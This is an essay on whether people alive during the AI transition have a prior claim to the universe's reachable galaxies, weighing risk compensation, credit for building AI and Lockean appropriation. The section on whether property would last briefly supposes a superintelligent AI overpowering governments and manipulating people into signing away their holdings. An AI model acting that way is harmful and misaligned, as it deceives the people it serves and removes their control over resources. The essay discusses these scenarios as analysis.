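# Do People Alive at the AI Transition Have a Prior Claim to the Universe's Resources?

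## What would be divided, and who claims it

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of it lies in other galaxies, which nobody owns, and until recently few people had reason to ask who should. The question may become practical if AI becomes better than people at nearly all work, because it could then design, build and launch spacecraft to settle distant stars, and the people alive at the time may decide who gets what. Some philosophers and writers on AI think those people should have first claim, because they ran the risks of the transition or made it possible, or because later people do not exist yet. Others think that being born earlier does not give anyone a stronger claim.

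### How much lies within reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters together, but the gaps between clusters are widening, and on the standard cosmological model they will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light leaving Earth today will therefore reach only a finite number of galaxies, however long it travels.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), gets the limit by subtraction. Light that set out at the Big Bang can cover at most 62.9 billion light years, on a grid that stretches along with space. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which is also the radius of the observable universe. The difference is the radius of everything that anyone leaving now could affect:

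62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

Volume scales with the cube of the radius, and (16.5 / 46.4)³ is about 0.045, so less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are within reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts this boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion of space has stretched light). Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

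The limit assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. Ord notes that if the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no finite limit on reachable galaxies, and that if dark energy grew stronger, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. The measurements available to him in 2021 favoured constant dark energy, to within about 10% on the relevant parameter.

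Estimates of the number of galaxies inside the limit range from about 4 billion to about 20 billion. The low figure comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates that self-copying probes leaving at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's energy with the most energy-intensive of the paper's designs. Ord calculates 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

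Two choices explain most of the gap. Ord uses the distance light itself can cover, which gives a sphere with nearly twice the volume that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach. He also assumes a higher density of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, following an estimate in *A Map of the Universe* of roughly 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord's more recent density figure implies 400 billion.

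Galaxies vary so much in size that they make a poor unit, so the larger figure is also given as an amount of matter, equal to about 20 billion Milky Ways. A rough check gives a similar result. Ord puts the mass-energy of the region at around 10⁵³ kg, of which 31% is matter. If the Milky Way weighs a trillion Suns, including its dark matter, that makes about 15 billion Milky Ways. Nobody knows how to make much use of 98% of this matter, which is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies.

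Speed makes a bigger difference than the choice of census. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed reaches the cube of that fraction of the matter, so a tenth of light speed gets a thousandth of it. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion slows them on the way, so their totals fall off even faster. Taking the living as 8 billion people, the equal shares are these:

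| What the count covers | Galaxies | Equal share per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Bright galaxies, probes leaving at 50% of light speed | 116 million | one galaxy among about 70 people |
| Bright galaxies, probes leaving at 80% of light speed | 762 million | about a tenth of a galaxy |
| Bright galaxies, probes leaving at 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | about half a galaxy |
| All galaxies, at the speed of light | 20 billion | two and a half galaxies |

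Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars comes to between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion for each living person. At this scale, a factor of five or even a hundred is unlikely to change any argument about priority. It matters more that the total is finite and that these equal shares go only to people alive today. If a trillion later people are included, the 20 billion galaxies come to one for about every fifty people.

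### Why an early division might last

The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to exceed human ability in nearly all work and makes large-scale space settlement feasible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it could be quick. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as humans do, the total would grow at roughly the AI rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Industry would also expand, first on Earth and then in space, where far more energy is available (Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output).

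Interstellar settlement could follow soon afterwards. The first ships would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building on arrival, not living people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, or one and a quarter per living person. They calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output.

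MacAskill and Moorhouse give two physical reasons for thinking that the first division of star systems would last. First, nothing can travel faster than light, so later rivals could not catch a probe already moving at close to that speed. Second, a settled star system may be easier to hold than to take, since an attacker has to cross an enormous distance for little gain, and a defender could surround the system with dust that would wreck anything arriving at near light speed. If so, the initial allocation would be "locked-in indefinitely". The second reason is less certain, since they say they know of no standard treatment of the question, and popular depictions of interstellar war tend to favour whoever strikes first.

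By Ord's figures, the expansion of the universe will have cut off each group of galaxies from all the others in about 150 billion years. Whatever division survived until then would become harder to change, because no outsider could challenge a group's holders for control of it.

There is no physical reason to hurry, though. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02%. Any pressure to decide early comes from rivals who might seize resources first, which is why Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests agreements to delay settlement and laws that expire unless renewed.

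A division also lasts only if whoever holds power respects it. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay against the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, argues that property rights are entries in government databases backed by somebody's power, and that a superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any government. The Aztecs' wealth, for example, did not stop the Spanish from taking their gold. Several AIs might find it useful to respect one another's holdings, but humans would not be parties to that arrangement, and an AI that nominally honoured contracts could still talk people into signing everything away. *Dos Capital* doubts that property would survive at the level of galaxies even if it survived on Earth. Enforcement would be harder there. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered a settled galaxy, its neighbours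 might not hear of it for millions of years.

Some people expect property to survive. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi proposes letting AIs own property, so that they come to rely on the property system and would lose out if they undermined it by stealing from humans. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* is among those *On Owning Galaxies* criticizes, replied in the comments on that piece. He grants that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But he sees a strong possibility that an aligned AI would follow its developer's written specification, roughly as a good remote worker follows instructions. The new order would then develop from the old one, and money could keep its value, partly because no one would have time to replace it. He defends this as only one scenario among many.

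The sceptics may well be right about what will happen, but that would not settle who should get what, a question that matters in practice unless AI takes everything. *On Owning Galaxies* itself holds that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth it found. Such an AI would need another distribution, and would have to work out whether to include people not yet born. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* addresses the same question. It objects to a scenario in which today's wealth becomes permanent rights over galaxies, arguing that the permanently poor would still suffer and die for lack of resources that others held.

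### The claimants and the strength of their claims

Countries and companies would probably make most of the claims in practice, but any moral case for them has to rest on the claims of the people they act for. Here, "living people" means the humans alive during the transition. "Later beings" means humans born after it and, if they have moral standing, digital minds (minds that run on computers) created after it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list wages, contracts and property among the legal rights such minds might one day hold.

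A priority claim is a claim that living people should come before later beings. It can be very large or fairly small, and much confusion comes from not saying which.

In its strongest form, the prior claim is to exclusive ownership. People alive at the transition would divide the 20 billion galaxies among themselves, two and a half each, and a child born a year later would get only what an owner chose to give.

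Someone might instead claim a larger than equal share for the living. Suppose 8 trillion people will live later. Equal division among everybody would give the living, as a group, about 0.1% of the endowment. Reserving 10% for them would make each living person more than a hundred times as rich as each later person, and would still leave 90% for the later people.

A guaranteed minimum is a still more modest claim. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cheerfully suggests that even if a few magnates captured everything, the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. Alexander's example is a forecast about one man's charity, whereas a guaranteed minimum would give people a right to the moon.

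Finally, the living might claim only the authority to decide what happens to the resources, not ownership of them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", a line that Forethought quotes in favour of temporary laws. Jefferson concluded that every constitution expires after 19 years. On his view, the authority passes from each generation to the next, so a generation that gave away galaxies for ever would exceed it.

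An argument for a guaranteed minimum is easily mistaken for an argument for ownership. Suppose everyone agrees that no living person should come out of the transition poor, and they set a generous floor of one star each. Eight billion stars is about 3% of the Milky Way's stars and eight trillionths of Ord's lowest estimate of the stars within reach. This would fully meet the demand for a minimum without establishing who should have the remaining 99.999999999%.

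*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs may well leave humanity a tiny sliver of the endowment, on which people could live extremely well, and keep the rest. The essay still treats this as a serious loss, because a sliver limits how far a mind could grow and how long a civilisation could last once the stars have burned out. That is a reason to set the floor higher than one star, but it would support exclusive ownership only if living people needed everything.

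Exclusive ownership also doesn't guarantee each person a minimum share. Even if the living collectively owned every galaxy, one person might hold nearly all of them and most others none.

People who favour priority offer quite different grounds for it:

- Living people bear the risks of the transition, including the risk that it kills them, and someone who bears a risk for others' benefit deserves compensation.
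- They built the technology that makes distant resources reachable, and so have a claim to what it yields.
- They come first, and whoever first takes an unowned thing may keep it.
- An outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who would otherwise never have existed is not worse off for getting a small share.
- Justice consists of the terms that rational parties accept because each gains by cooperating, and later beings cannot yet offer or withhold anything.

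The main opposing principle is temporal neutrality, which holds that when someone lives does not in itself affect how much they count. This conflicts with the argument that people have a prior claim simply because they came first. The argument from risk is compatible with it, since someone who took a risk for the sake of others might be owed something whenever they lived.

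## Compensation for bearing the risk

Many AI researchers think the technology they work on could kill everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the true figure is anywhere near that, everyone alive is carrying a serious risk, including billions of people who will never work for an AI company or own shares in one. The argument for compensating them goes like this:

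1. Building advanced AI exposes everyone alive to a risk of death.
2. Most of these people did not consent to it.
3. Someone who bears a serious risk for other people's gain, without having consented, has a claim to a share of that gain.
4. Therefore most people alive at the transition have a claim to a share of what it yields.

The conclusion doesn't establish how large the share is or whether later beings should get less. It would support exclusive ownership only if the fair share were nearly everything.

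Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but bears a portion of its risk anyway. They argue that fairness requires that she also get a "commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well. From this they derive an aim for AI policy, universal benefit, under which each person living through the transition, and anyone else it might harm, should receive "some share of the benefit" to make up for the risk.

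They hedge this aim. Because they try to stay neutral between moral outlooks, they say only that anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to want the benefits shared. They ask for a "reasonable degree" of compensation or benefit-sharing and give no figure. The group with a claim includes "at least" all humans alive at the time, which leaves room for later beings. But the word "commensurate" is ambiguous, and *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary under the paper's earlier title, restates the aim as a proportional benefit for everyone. A proportional share of the cosmic endowment could be two and a half galaxies, far more than the pension that could count as "some share".

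### Consent to the risk

Most people clearly never agreed to the risk, but people endanger one another without asking all the time. As Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, if everyone affected had to consent, any resident could stop anyone else from driving through town or heating a house with coal. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines whether we could avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold or by requiring compensation for every infringement of the right. Both approaches have serious practical problems. Under a general duty to compensate, for example, every driver might owe something to every pedestrian for miles around. Premise 3 therefore has to be limited to unusual risks, which surely include a 5% or 10% chance of death.

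AI also differs from traffic in who endangers whom. Drivers put each other at risk, and in return each of them gets to drive. *Risk* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalizes from such exchanges: exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking "that works to her advantage". The girl in Azerbaijan poses no danger to an AI company, so she has no risk to exchange, and the arrangement can work to her advantage only if she benefits when AI goes well. This is probably the best case for universal benefit. It also suggests that she should get enough to be better off with the whole gamble than without it.

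Some philosophers deny that payment can replace consent. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, discusses Peter Railton's complaint that compensation used this way becomes just "a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends", and imagines a bully who pays his victim in full after every violation. If building AI is wrong because people have not consented, the remedy is to ask them first, or to stop. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that would implement such a ban. Giving people a galaxy afterwards would not supply the missing consent. Hayenhjelm does think that compensation can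 fully repair a wrong if it expresses regret, but the regret would have to come from the wrongdoers, and later beings had no part in the wrong.

### Harm, risk and profit

The argument tends to conflate three principles that lead to claims of very different sizes. The first is that people should be compensated for harm they suffer. The second is that people should get something for bearing a risk even if no harm follows. The third is an investor's principle, that whoever bears the risk of loss should share in the profit.

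A case in Endörfer (2025), *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the difference between compensating people for harm and paying them for risk. Ten million people live under flight paths and get no benefit from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, and one of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. If the arm is worth $2 million, payment for risk would give each of the ten million people $2, including Jeb. Compensation for harm would give $2 million to Jeb and the same to each of the nine or so others likely to suffer such an injury. The total is $20 million either way, but Endörfer thinks it callous to give Jeb only an amount discounted by how unlikely his injury was. Discussions of compensation generally offer only these two options, according to Ferretti in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition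 and ex ante Compensation*.

Extinction is different, because the harm falls on everyone or on no one. If AI kills everybody, no one is left to pay or collect compensation, and if it spares everybody, there is no victim to compensate. People whom the transition injures or ruins could still claim for that harm, perhaps a lot, but living people could claim nothing on this basis for an extinction that never happened.

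People alive at the transition could still claim payment for the risk. Suppose a stranger holds a revolver loaded with one bullet to a woman's head and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty. Most people would think he owes her something. But the amount is limited. Robert Nozick, whom Hayenhjelm quotes, defines full compensation as leaving a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been. Robert Goodin describes it as the "exact equivalent – neither more nor less" of what she lost. Any payment beyond that is a gift or needs a different argument.

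A share of the profit has no such ceiling. If profit should go to whoever carries the downside, and living people carry all of it, they get the entire cosmic endowment. But shareholders get a company's profits because they put up money on those terms, not simply because they bear risk. Hansson describes people who live near a polluting factory and bear all of the health risk from its pollution, but get a much smaller share of the economic gains. That seems unfair, and it might justify cleaner air, compensation or a bigger share of the gains for the neighbours, but it would not make them the factory's owners.

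The endowment may also not be the profit from this risk. If a safer approach to AI took a century longer, the expansion of space would put only about 300 more galaxies beyond the reach of later beings, who could easily spare them. Living people would lose much more from the delay. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon free people from ageing, so the speed of the transition, which Bostrom modelled in detail in 2026, could determine whether someone alive today lives to see it. To that extent, living people would be taking the risk for their own gain, and premise 3 would not apply.

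The profit argument is stronger if there is no safer approach. Suppose the risk would be just as high a century from now, and someone has to take it if anyone is ever to reach the stars. Then later beings would owe everything they have to the generation that took it. Even so, volunteers in the first trial of a vaccine don't get to own all the doses. They get payment, treatment if something goes wrong, and perhaps the vaccine before anyone else. People exposed to the risk without volunteering would deserve more than that, but it is hard to see why they should get everything.

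### What a 10% risk would cost

US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. Jones multiplies this by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000 per person. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which would give:

0.10 × $10 million = $1 million per person

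8.2 billion people × $1 million = $8.2 quadrillion

The total is about a hundred times what the whole world produced in 2017, so nobody could pay it in advance, but it is tiny compared with the output of a star. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be worth about $5 quintillion every second, so 1.5 milliseconds of the Sun's output would cover the total. Energy would be far cheaper if that much were for sale, but even at a millionth of that price, less than half an hour of output would be enough, and there are at least 10²¹ stars within reach.

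The $10 million figure is American, and using it worldwide is contestable. Jones calculates that it equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*). Applying the same ratio to someone living on $3 a day values her life at about $200,000 and the 10% risk at about $20,000, a fiftieth of what an American would get for the same risk. Using a single figure for everyone avoids this insulting disparity, but that figure doesn't reflect how much poor people would themselves trade for safety.

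The $10 million figure is also based on small risks. It implies that a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, but a 10% chance is a thousand times larger, and many people would refuse to accept it for a million dollars. The amount they would require could be several times higher, or much more for some people, and still be far less than a galaxy is worth.

The compensation owed could also be lower, because many people stand to gain from the same gamble. Suppose a successful transition gave someone extra years of healthy life worth another $10 million. A 90% chance of that is worth $9 million, nine times the price of the risk, so by Nozick's test nobody would owe her anything more. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Bostrom and colleagues caution that charging people for the harm they risk without crediting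 them for the good they do could discourage useful experiments. But the benefits count as compensation for the girl in Azerbaijan only if she actually receives the medicine.

That supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone alive, as do other arguments that don't depend on bearing a risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology, on grounds of human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, shared knowledge and global economic justice. They concede that the claim from human rights is "capped", because it ends once people's basic needs are met. Compensation is limited by the size of the loss, so a rich person who needs nothing could still claim it. One star per person would be far more than enough to meet basic needs or to compensate for the loss.

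### The dead, the risk-takers and earlier generations

A promise of compensation is worth nothing to someone who dies before it arrives. Bostrom and colleagues have this problem in mind when they propose what they call the Risk Compensation Principle: policymakers should consider arranging payment for the chance of harm, especially where nobody could pay after the harm because the victim would be dead. Since no one can raise $8.2 quadrillion beforehand, the money would have to come out of the proceeds if things go well. It would then need to be large enough to make up for the chance of never receiving it. If the risk is *p* and a life is worth *L*, the payment *X* that balances the gamble satisfies (1 − *p*)*X* = *pL*, so

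*X* = *pL* / (1 − *p*)

| Risk of death | Payment to each survivor | Total for 8.2 billion people | Equivalent output of the Sun at five cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101,000 | $0.83 quadrillion | 0.16 milliseconds |
| 10% | $1.1 million | $9.1 quadrillion | 1.7 milliseconds |
| 50% | $10 million | $82 quadrillion | 15 milliseconds |
| 99% | $990 million | $8.1 quintillion | 1.5 seconds |

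All of this assumes that some payment could compensate for the risk. Most people would refuse a 99% chance of death for any payment, and some would refuse even a 10% chance. That is a strong reason not to expose them to the risk, but it does little to show that the survivors should own the universe, because even a thousand galaxies would not compensate people whom no payment could satisfy.

People alive at the transition would probably value a lower risk more than compensation for bearing it. Someone facing a 10% chance of death, for example, would presumably rather have it cut to 5% than receive another galaxy. In Jones's baseline model, which assumes a 1% risk and gives no weight to future generations, it is still optimal to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to reduce the danger. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that the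 case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on special concern for the far future.

Dividing the galaxies equally among everyone alive would reward the people who created the danger along with those who had no say in it. A researcher who joins a company to build superintelligence has accepted the risk, and if she has stock options, she is already getting a share of the profit. One commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal in which AI companies sell shares to the public, found it hard to accept a huge windfall for people who had increased the risk of extinction. Compensating only the bystanders, or subtracting what the risk-takers owe, would be fairer, but then people would no longer have a claim simply because they are alive.

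Who should provide the compensation is also an awkward question. AI developers, their investors and the governments that permit them impose the risk, but if the compensation comes out of the cosmic endowment, later beings lose resources because of something that happened before they existed. Defenders of the argument can reply that later beings benefit from the gamble, and that people who benefit from a wrong may owe its victims something even if they did nothing wrong themselves. This seems reasonable if later beings owe a few milliseconds of sunshine, but much less so if they owe everything they would otherwise have had.

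People who lived under the threat of nuclear war were never compensated for it, and most had no say in it. Hansson mentions that the Pentagon put secret values on an accidental nuclear strike and on failing to respond to an attack, and used them in designing its command and control devices. If bearing a risk of catastrophe earns someone a share of the universe, these people earned one too, and many of them are dead. The failure to compensate them doesn't show that people alive at the AI transition are owed nothing, and Bostrom and colleagues say that people often overlook imposed risks outside AI too. A big enough nuclear war would have kept humanity from ever reaching the universe's resources, so everyone who comes later benefits from its not having happened, even though nuclear weapons, unlike AI, did not make those resources reachable. Applied consistently, the principle gives a share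 to everyone who has borne such a risk, whether or not they are still alive. People who die before the transition ends would have a claim for the same reason.

### Whether later beings bear the risk too

Extinction would also prevent every later being from existing. If that counts as a risk to them, they have more at stake than anyone, since living people have at least had part of their lives. Jones cites work by Ord and MacAskill on the potentially trillions of future people whose existence depends on what current generations do about AI and other dangers. These people haven't consented and couldn't. The argument would then apply to them as much as to the girl in Azerbaijan, and would give the living no priority. If everyone who bore the risk got an equal share, nearly all the endowment would go to later beings.

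The opposite answer is that a person who never exists loses nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. (Whether non-existence can be a loss is disputed, and much of the ethics of existing people depends on the answer.) Any later being who claimed compensation would exist only because the gamble had succeeded, so she could hardly complain that it might have failed. On this view, only living people bore the risk of extinction, so only they should be compensated for it. Their claim would still be no larger than what would compensate them for that risk, which leaves almost all of the endowment to divide on other grounds.

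Even on this second view, some later beings could have a claim, because AI could go badly without killing everyone. Bostrom and colleagues worry about "mind crime", which includes the mistreatment of sentient digital minds, and they think digital minds may well come to far outnumber all others. A digital mind that suffers as a result of the transition has actually been harmed and, unlike a victim of extinction, may still be there to receive compensation. It would also seem to be covered by the universal-benefit aim, as someone the transition has "negatively affected". If there were many such minds, most of the valid claims for harm could come from later beings.

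## Having built the technology and having come first

Compensation for risk is limited by the size of the risk, but people who make something usually get to keep all of it, however much it turns out to be worth. A carpenter doesn't have to give up her table once she has recovered the cost of the wood. If the people alive at the transition built AI, and AI puts the galaxies within reach, perhaps the galaxies are the product of their work. Living people could also claim the galaxies simply because they got there first.

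### Who built AI

The engineers who design and train AI models have an obvious claim to have made them, as do the investors who pay for the chips, but both groups had a lot of help. Taxpayers funded universities and much of the early research. Millions of people wrote the text that the models learned from, miners dug up the metals in the hardware, and the logic came from mathematicians who died long before the first computer was built.

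Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the term "global tree of knowledge" for the ideas that past generations built up (they trace AI back to the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole) and the network of people and institutions that adds to them today. No person, company or country could have produced it alone. They base two arguments on this for giving everyone a share of AI's benefits.

One argument is that science is a practice each generation inherits, with a norm that people who draw on its shared knowledge should also contribute to it. AI companies draw on it heavily, so they should give something back. If publishing the design of a powerful AI would be dangerous, they could provide useful services or money instead. The other argument is that people working now should get something in return for contributing to a joint effort, and nearly everyone contributes to AI, if only by paying taxes or keeping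 the trains running.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that AI developers owe something for the public knowledge they use, because they process it on an industrial scale to make something they can sell. They distinguish this from passively receiving a public good, like a neighbour's fireworks, for which people might owe nothing. They have more trouble with small children and the inhabitants of remote islands, who may have contributed nothing. Since nobody could work out each person's contribution, they think the best practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits. That is a sensible way to run a payment scheme, but a toddler who gets a share this way hasn't earned it.

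The argument therefore makes a fairly good case for widening the claim from a few companies to most living people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve more than others, and reject only a claim to exclusive benefit. But if the engineers can't claim everything because other people helped them, neither can the living, who had help from the dead.

Roughly 100 billion people lived and died before the present generation. If everyone who ever lived got equal credit for human knowledge, the living would have about 7% of it. Their share of the credit for AI could be lower, because some of the dead, such as Boole, contributed more than most people, or higher, because most of the researchers who ever worked on AI are probably still alive. Whatever the right figure is, some of the credit belongs to the dead, so either their claims lapse or somebody inherits them. Their natural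 heirs would be their descendants, but a child born in 2300 will be descended from them just as much as anyone alive today.

The norm of giving back favours later beings even more directly. A generation cannot repay dead contributors such as Leibniz, but it can add to what it received and pass it on. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest reinvesting the returns in the education, health and well-being of people who will carry on the work. On this view, the living owe a debt to their successors because they inherited knowledge, so that inheritance is an odd basis for a claim against those successors.

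Later beings will also contribute. A galaxy is not much use until somebody has built something there, and that could take a very long time. If work earns a share, the people or digital minds who spend a million years settling a galaxy may have earned more of it than someone who wrote a web page that ended up in a training set.

### From the tool to what it reaches

Even if the living had sole credit for AI, they would not have made the galaxies. Someone who builds the first ship to reach an island has a claim to the ship, but building it doesn't give them a claim to the island. Mazor (2022) thinks, in *On environmental justice, Part II*, that people should own the vegetables they grow themselves, but that natural resources need a different rule because no human labour created them. By that test, the builders of AI could own the models, the chips and even the space probes, but not the stars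 the probes are sent to.

The builders could fairly answer that an unreachable galaxy is worth nothing to anyone, so they created nearly all of its value. But how much they added depends on what would have happened without them. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, applies a similar test to patents. An inventor who patents a device takes away nothing that people would have had without her, but someone else would probably have invented it eventually. He therefore suggests patents should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken.

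Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of obstetric forceps. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed them in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1723 the surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device, which he had invented independently. By Nozick's test, an exclusive right to forceps should have lasted about a century.

Now suppose that all of today's AI researchers had taken up other careers, and that someone would have built the same AI a thousand years later. At three galaxies a year, the head start would keep only about 3,000 from slipping out of reach, or one for every 2.7 million living people. (It also brings forward new medicines and much else, but the living and their near descendants would enjoy most of that themselves.)

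If nobody else would ever have built AI, perhaps because civilization would have collapsed first, the builders would deserve credit for making all of the universe's reachable resources accessible. No single company could plausibly claim this, since several are building much the same thing at the same time. The claim is harder to rule out for a whole generation. But even then, that generation would deserve credit only for providing access, and like a locksmith who opens a vault no one else could open, it wouldn't be entitled to keep the contents.

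### Taking an unowned galaxy

People can base a claim on coming first even if they haven't made anything. The classic version of this claim is in *Two Treatises of Government*, by the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. He starts from the idea that the earth belongs to everyone in common, but each person owns his body and therefore his labour. When someone takes something out of its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his property, "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others".

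Nozick is broadly sympathetic to private property, but he is puzzled by the idea that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. He asks whether, if he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea and its molecules spread evenly through the water, he would own the sea or would just have wasted the juice. If the idea is that labour makes things more valuable, he asks why the labourer should get the whole object rather than just the value he added.

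It is also unclear how far such a claim extends. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole universe. *Mars* has attracted real proposals at both ends of the scale. *John Locke on How Things That Are No One's Property Become Someone's Property* (2017) predicts that other people would treat the first lasting settlement as owning its site and a few kilometres around it. Capitalism Magazine's *Mars* (2004) describes a proposal by the philosopher Harry Binswanger under which the first person to live there and return alive would own the entire planet. (Existing treaty law, which forbids countries to appropriate celestial bodies, is a separate obstacle.)

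Even Binswanger's rule would not give anyone a galaxy at the time of the AI transition, because it requires somebody to go there. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, and most other reachable galaxies are billions. Unless people alive at the transition survive that long, the first to work on a distant galaxy will be a later being or a machine, so Locke's labour argument, taken at face value, favours later beings.

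Living people could reply that a probe works for whoever sent it, as a hired hand does. This might give the sender a title when the probe arrives, but it is hard to see how the sender could have one before launch. And if the probe carries a digital mind with moral standing, Locke's premise suggests that the mind owns its labour unless it has agreed to work for someone else.

### Enough, and as good

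Among people alive now, Locke's condition is easy to meet. If 8 billion people took a galaxy each, 12 billion would be left. But if each newborn also took one, at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the remaining galaxies would run out in about ninety years, leaving none for anyone born later.

Nozick sets out an argument that this would undo every earlier claim too. Call the child Z and the person who took the last galaxy Y. Y left Z without enough, so Y wasn't allowed to take it. That means X, who took the second-to-last galaxy, left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X wasn't allowed to take his either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to A, who took the first galaxy when there were 20 billion of them. If the condition protects everyone who will ever live, and the galaxies will eventually run out, nobody can permanently own even one.

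Living people could avoid this result by reading "others" to mean only their contemporaries. Benditt (2015), in *Private Land Ownership and Its Limitations*, notes that Locke doesn't discuss future generations, so Locke's text doesn't settle whether they count. But anyone who leaves later people out would need a reason, and many philosophers think date of birth is too arbitrary to be a good one.

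Nozick thinks the argument is too hasty, and he prefers a weaker condition. Under it, Z is wronged if she is worse off because she can no longer freely use what other people have taken and they don't compensate her, but not merely because she has lost the chance to acquire a galaxy. Nozick believes a free market will meet this condition in practice, because private property makes society so much more productive that even people who own no land gain from it. *Locke and Nozick on the Justification of Property* finds a very similar argument in Locke.

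The argument now depends on what Z would have had otherwise, and Nozick admits he hasn't worked out the right baseline. He takes it to be very low on Earth, because life without any private property would be poor, but it could be much higher in space. Once probes are cheap, anyone who found a galaxy unclaimed could send one and start using it, so she loses a lot if she is excluded. If a trillion later people shared the reachable stars, each would have at least a billion, even on Ord's lowest estimate. Owners who shut these people out would have to leave them at least as well off as they would be with a billion stars each, unless free use would have led to so much fighting and waste that it was worth far less.

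Nozick describes a traveller who reaches the only water in a desert several miles ahead of the others and claims all of it. He agrees that the traveller may not do this. He contrasts the traveller with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals and sells it only on her own terms, which takes nothing from people that they would otherwise have had. Living people are like the researcher when they build AI, but much more like the traveller when they claim the galaxies, since the galaxies have been visible for a long time and later beings are already on their way.

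In *Down With the Lockean Proviso* (2009), Michael Makovi objects to any such condition. Following the economist Harold Demsetz, he argues that property emerges when there is no longer enough for everyone, so a rule that permits ownership only while there is plenty forbids it just when people need it. That is a good reason to have owners, but it doesn't settle who they should be. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, argues that even if people fully own themselves, it doesn't follow that they may divide the world's resources very unequally.

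Living people also can't avoid the problem by claiming the galaxies jointly, as humanity. Nozick points out that believers in collective ownership also have to explain how a group came to own a territory and why outsiders have no right to it. Eight billion people would need to explain their claim to galaxies they have never visited, just as one person would.

### Dividing nature equally

Left-libertarians accept that people own themselves and what they make, but they think natural resources should belong to everyone equally. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace the idea to Thomas Paine, who held that the uncultivated earth is the common property of all. They name Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne as recent defenders of a global resource trust. Each living person's share depends on whether the unborn are also entitled to one.

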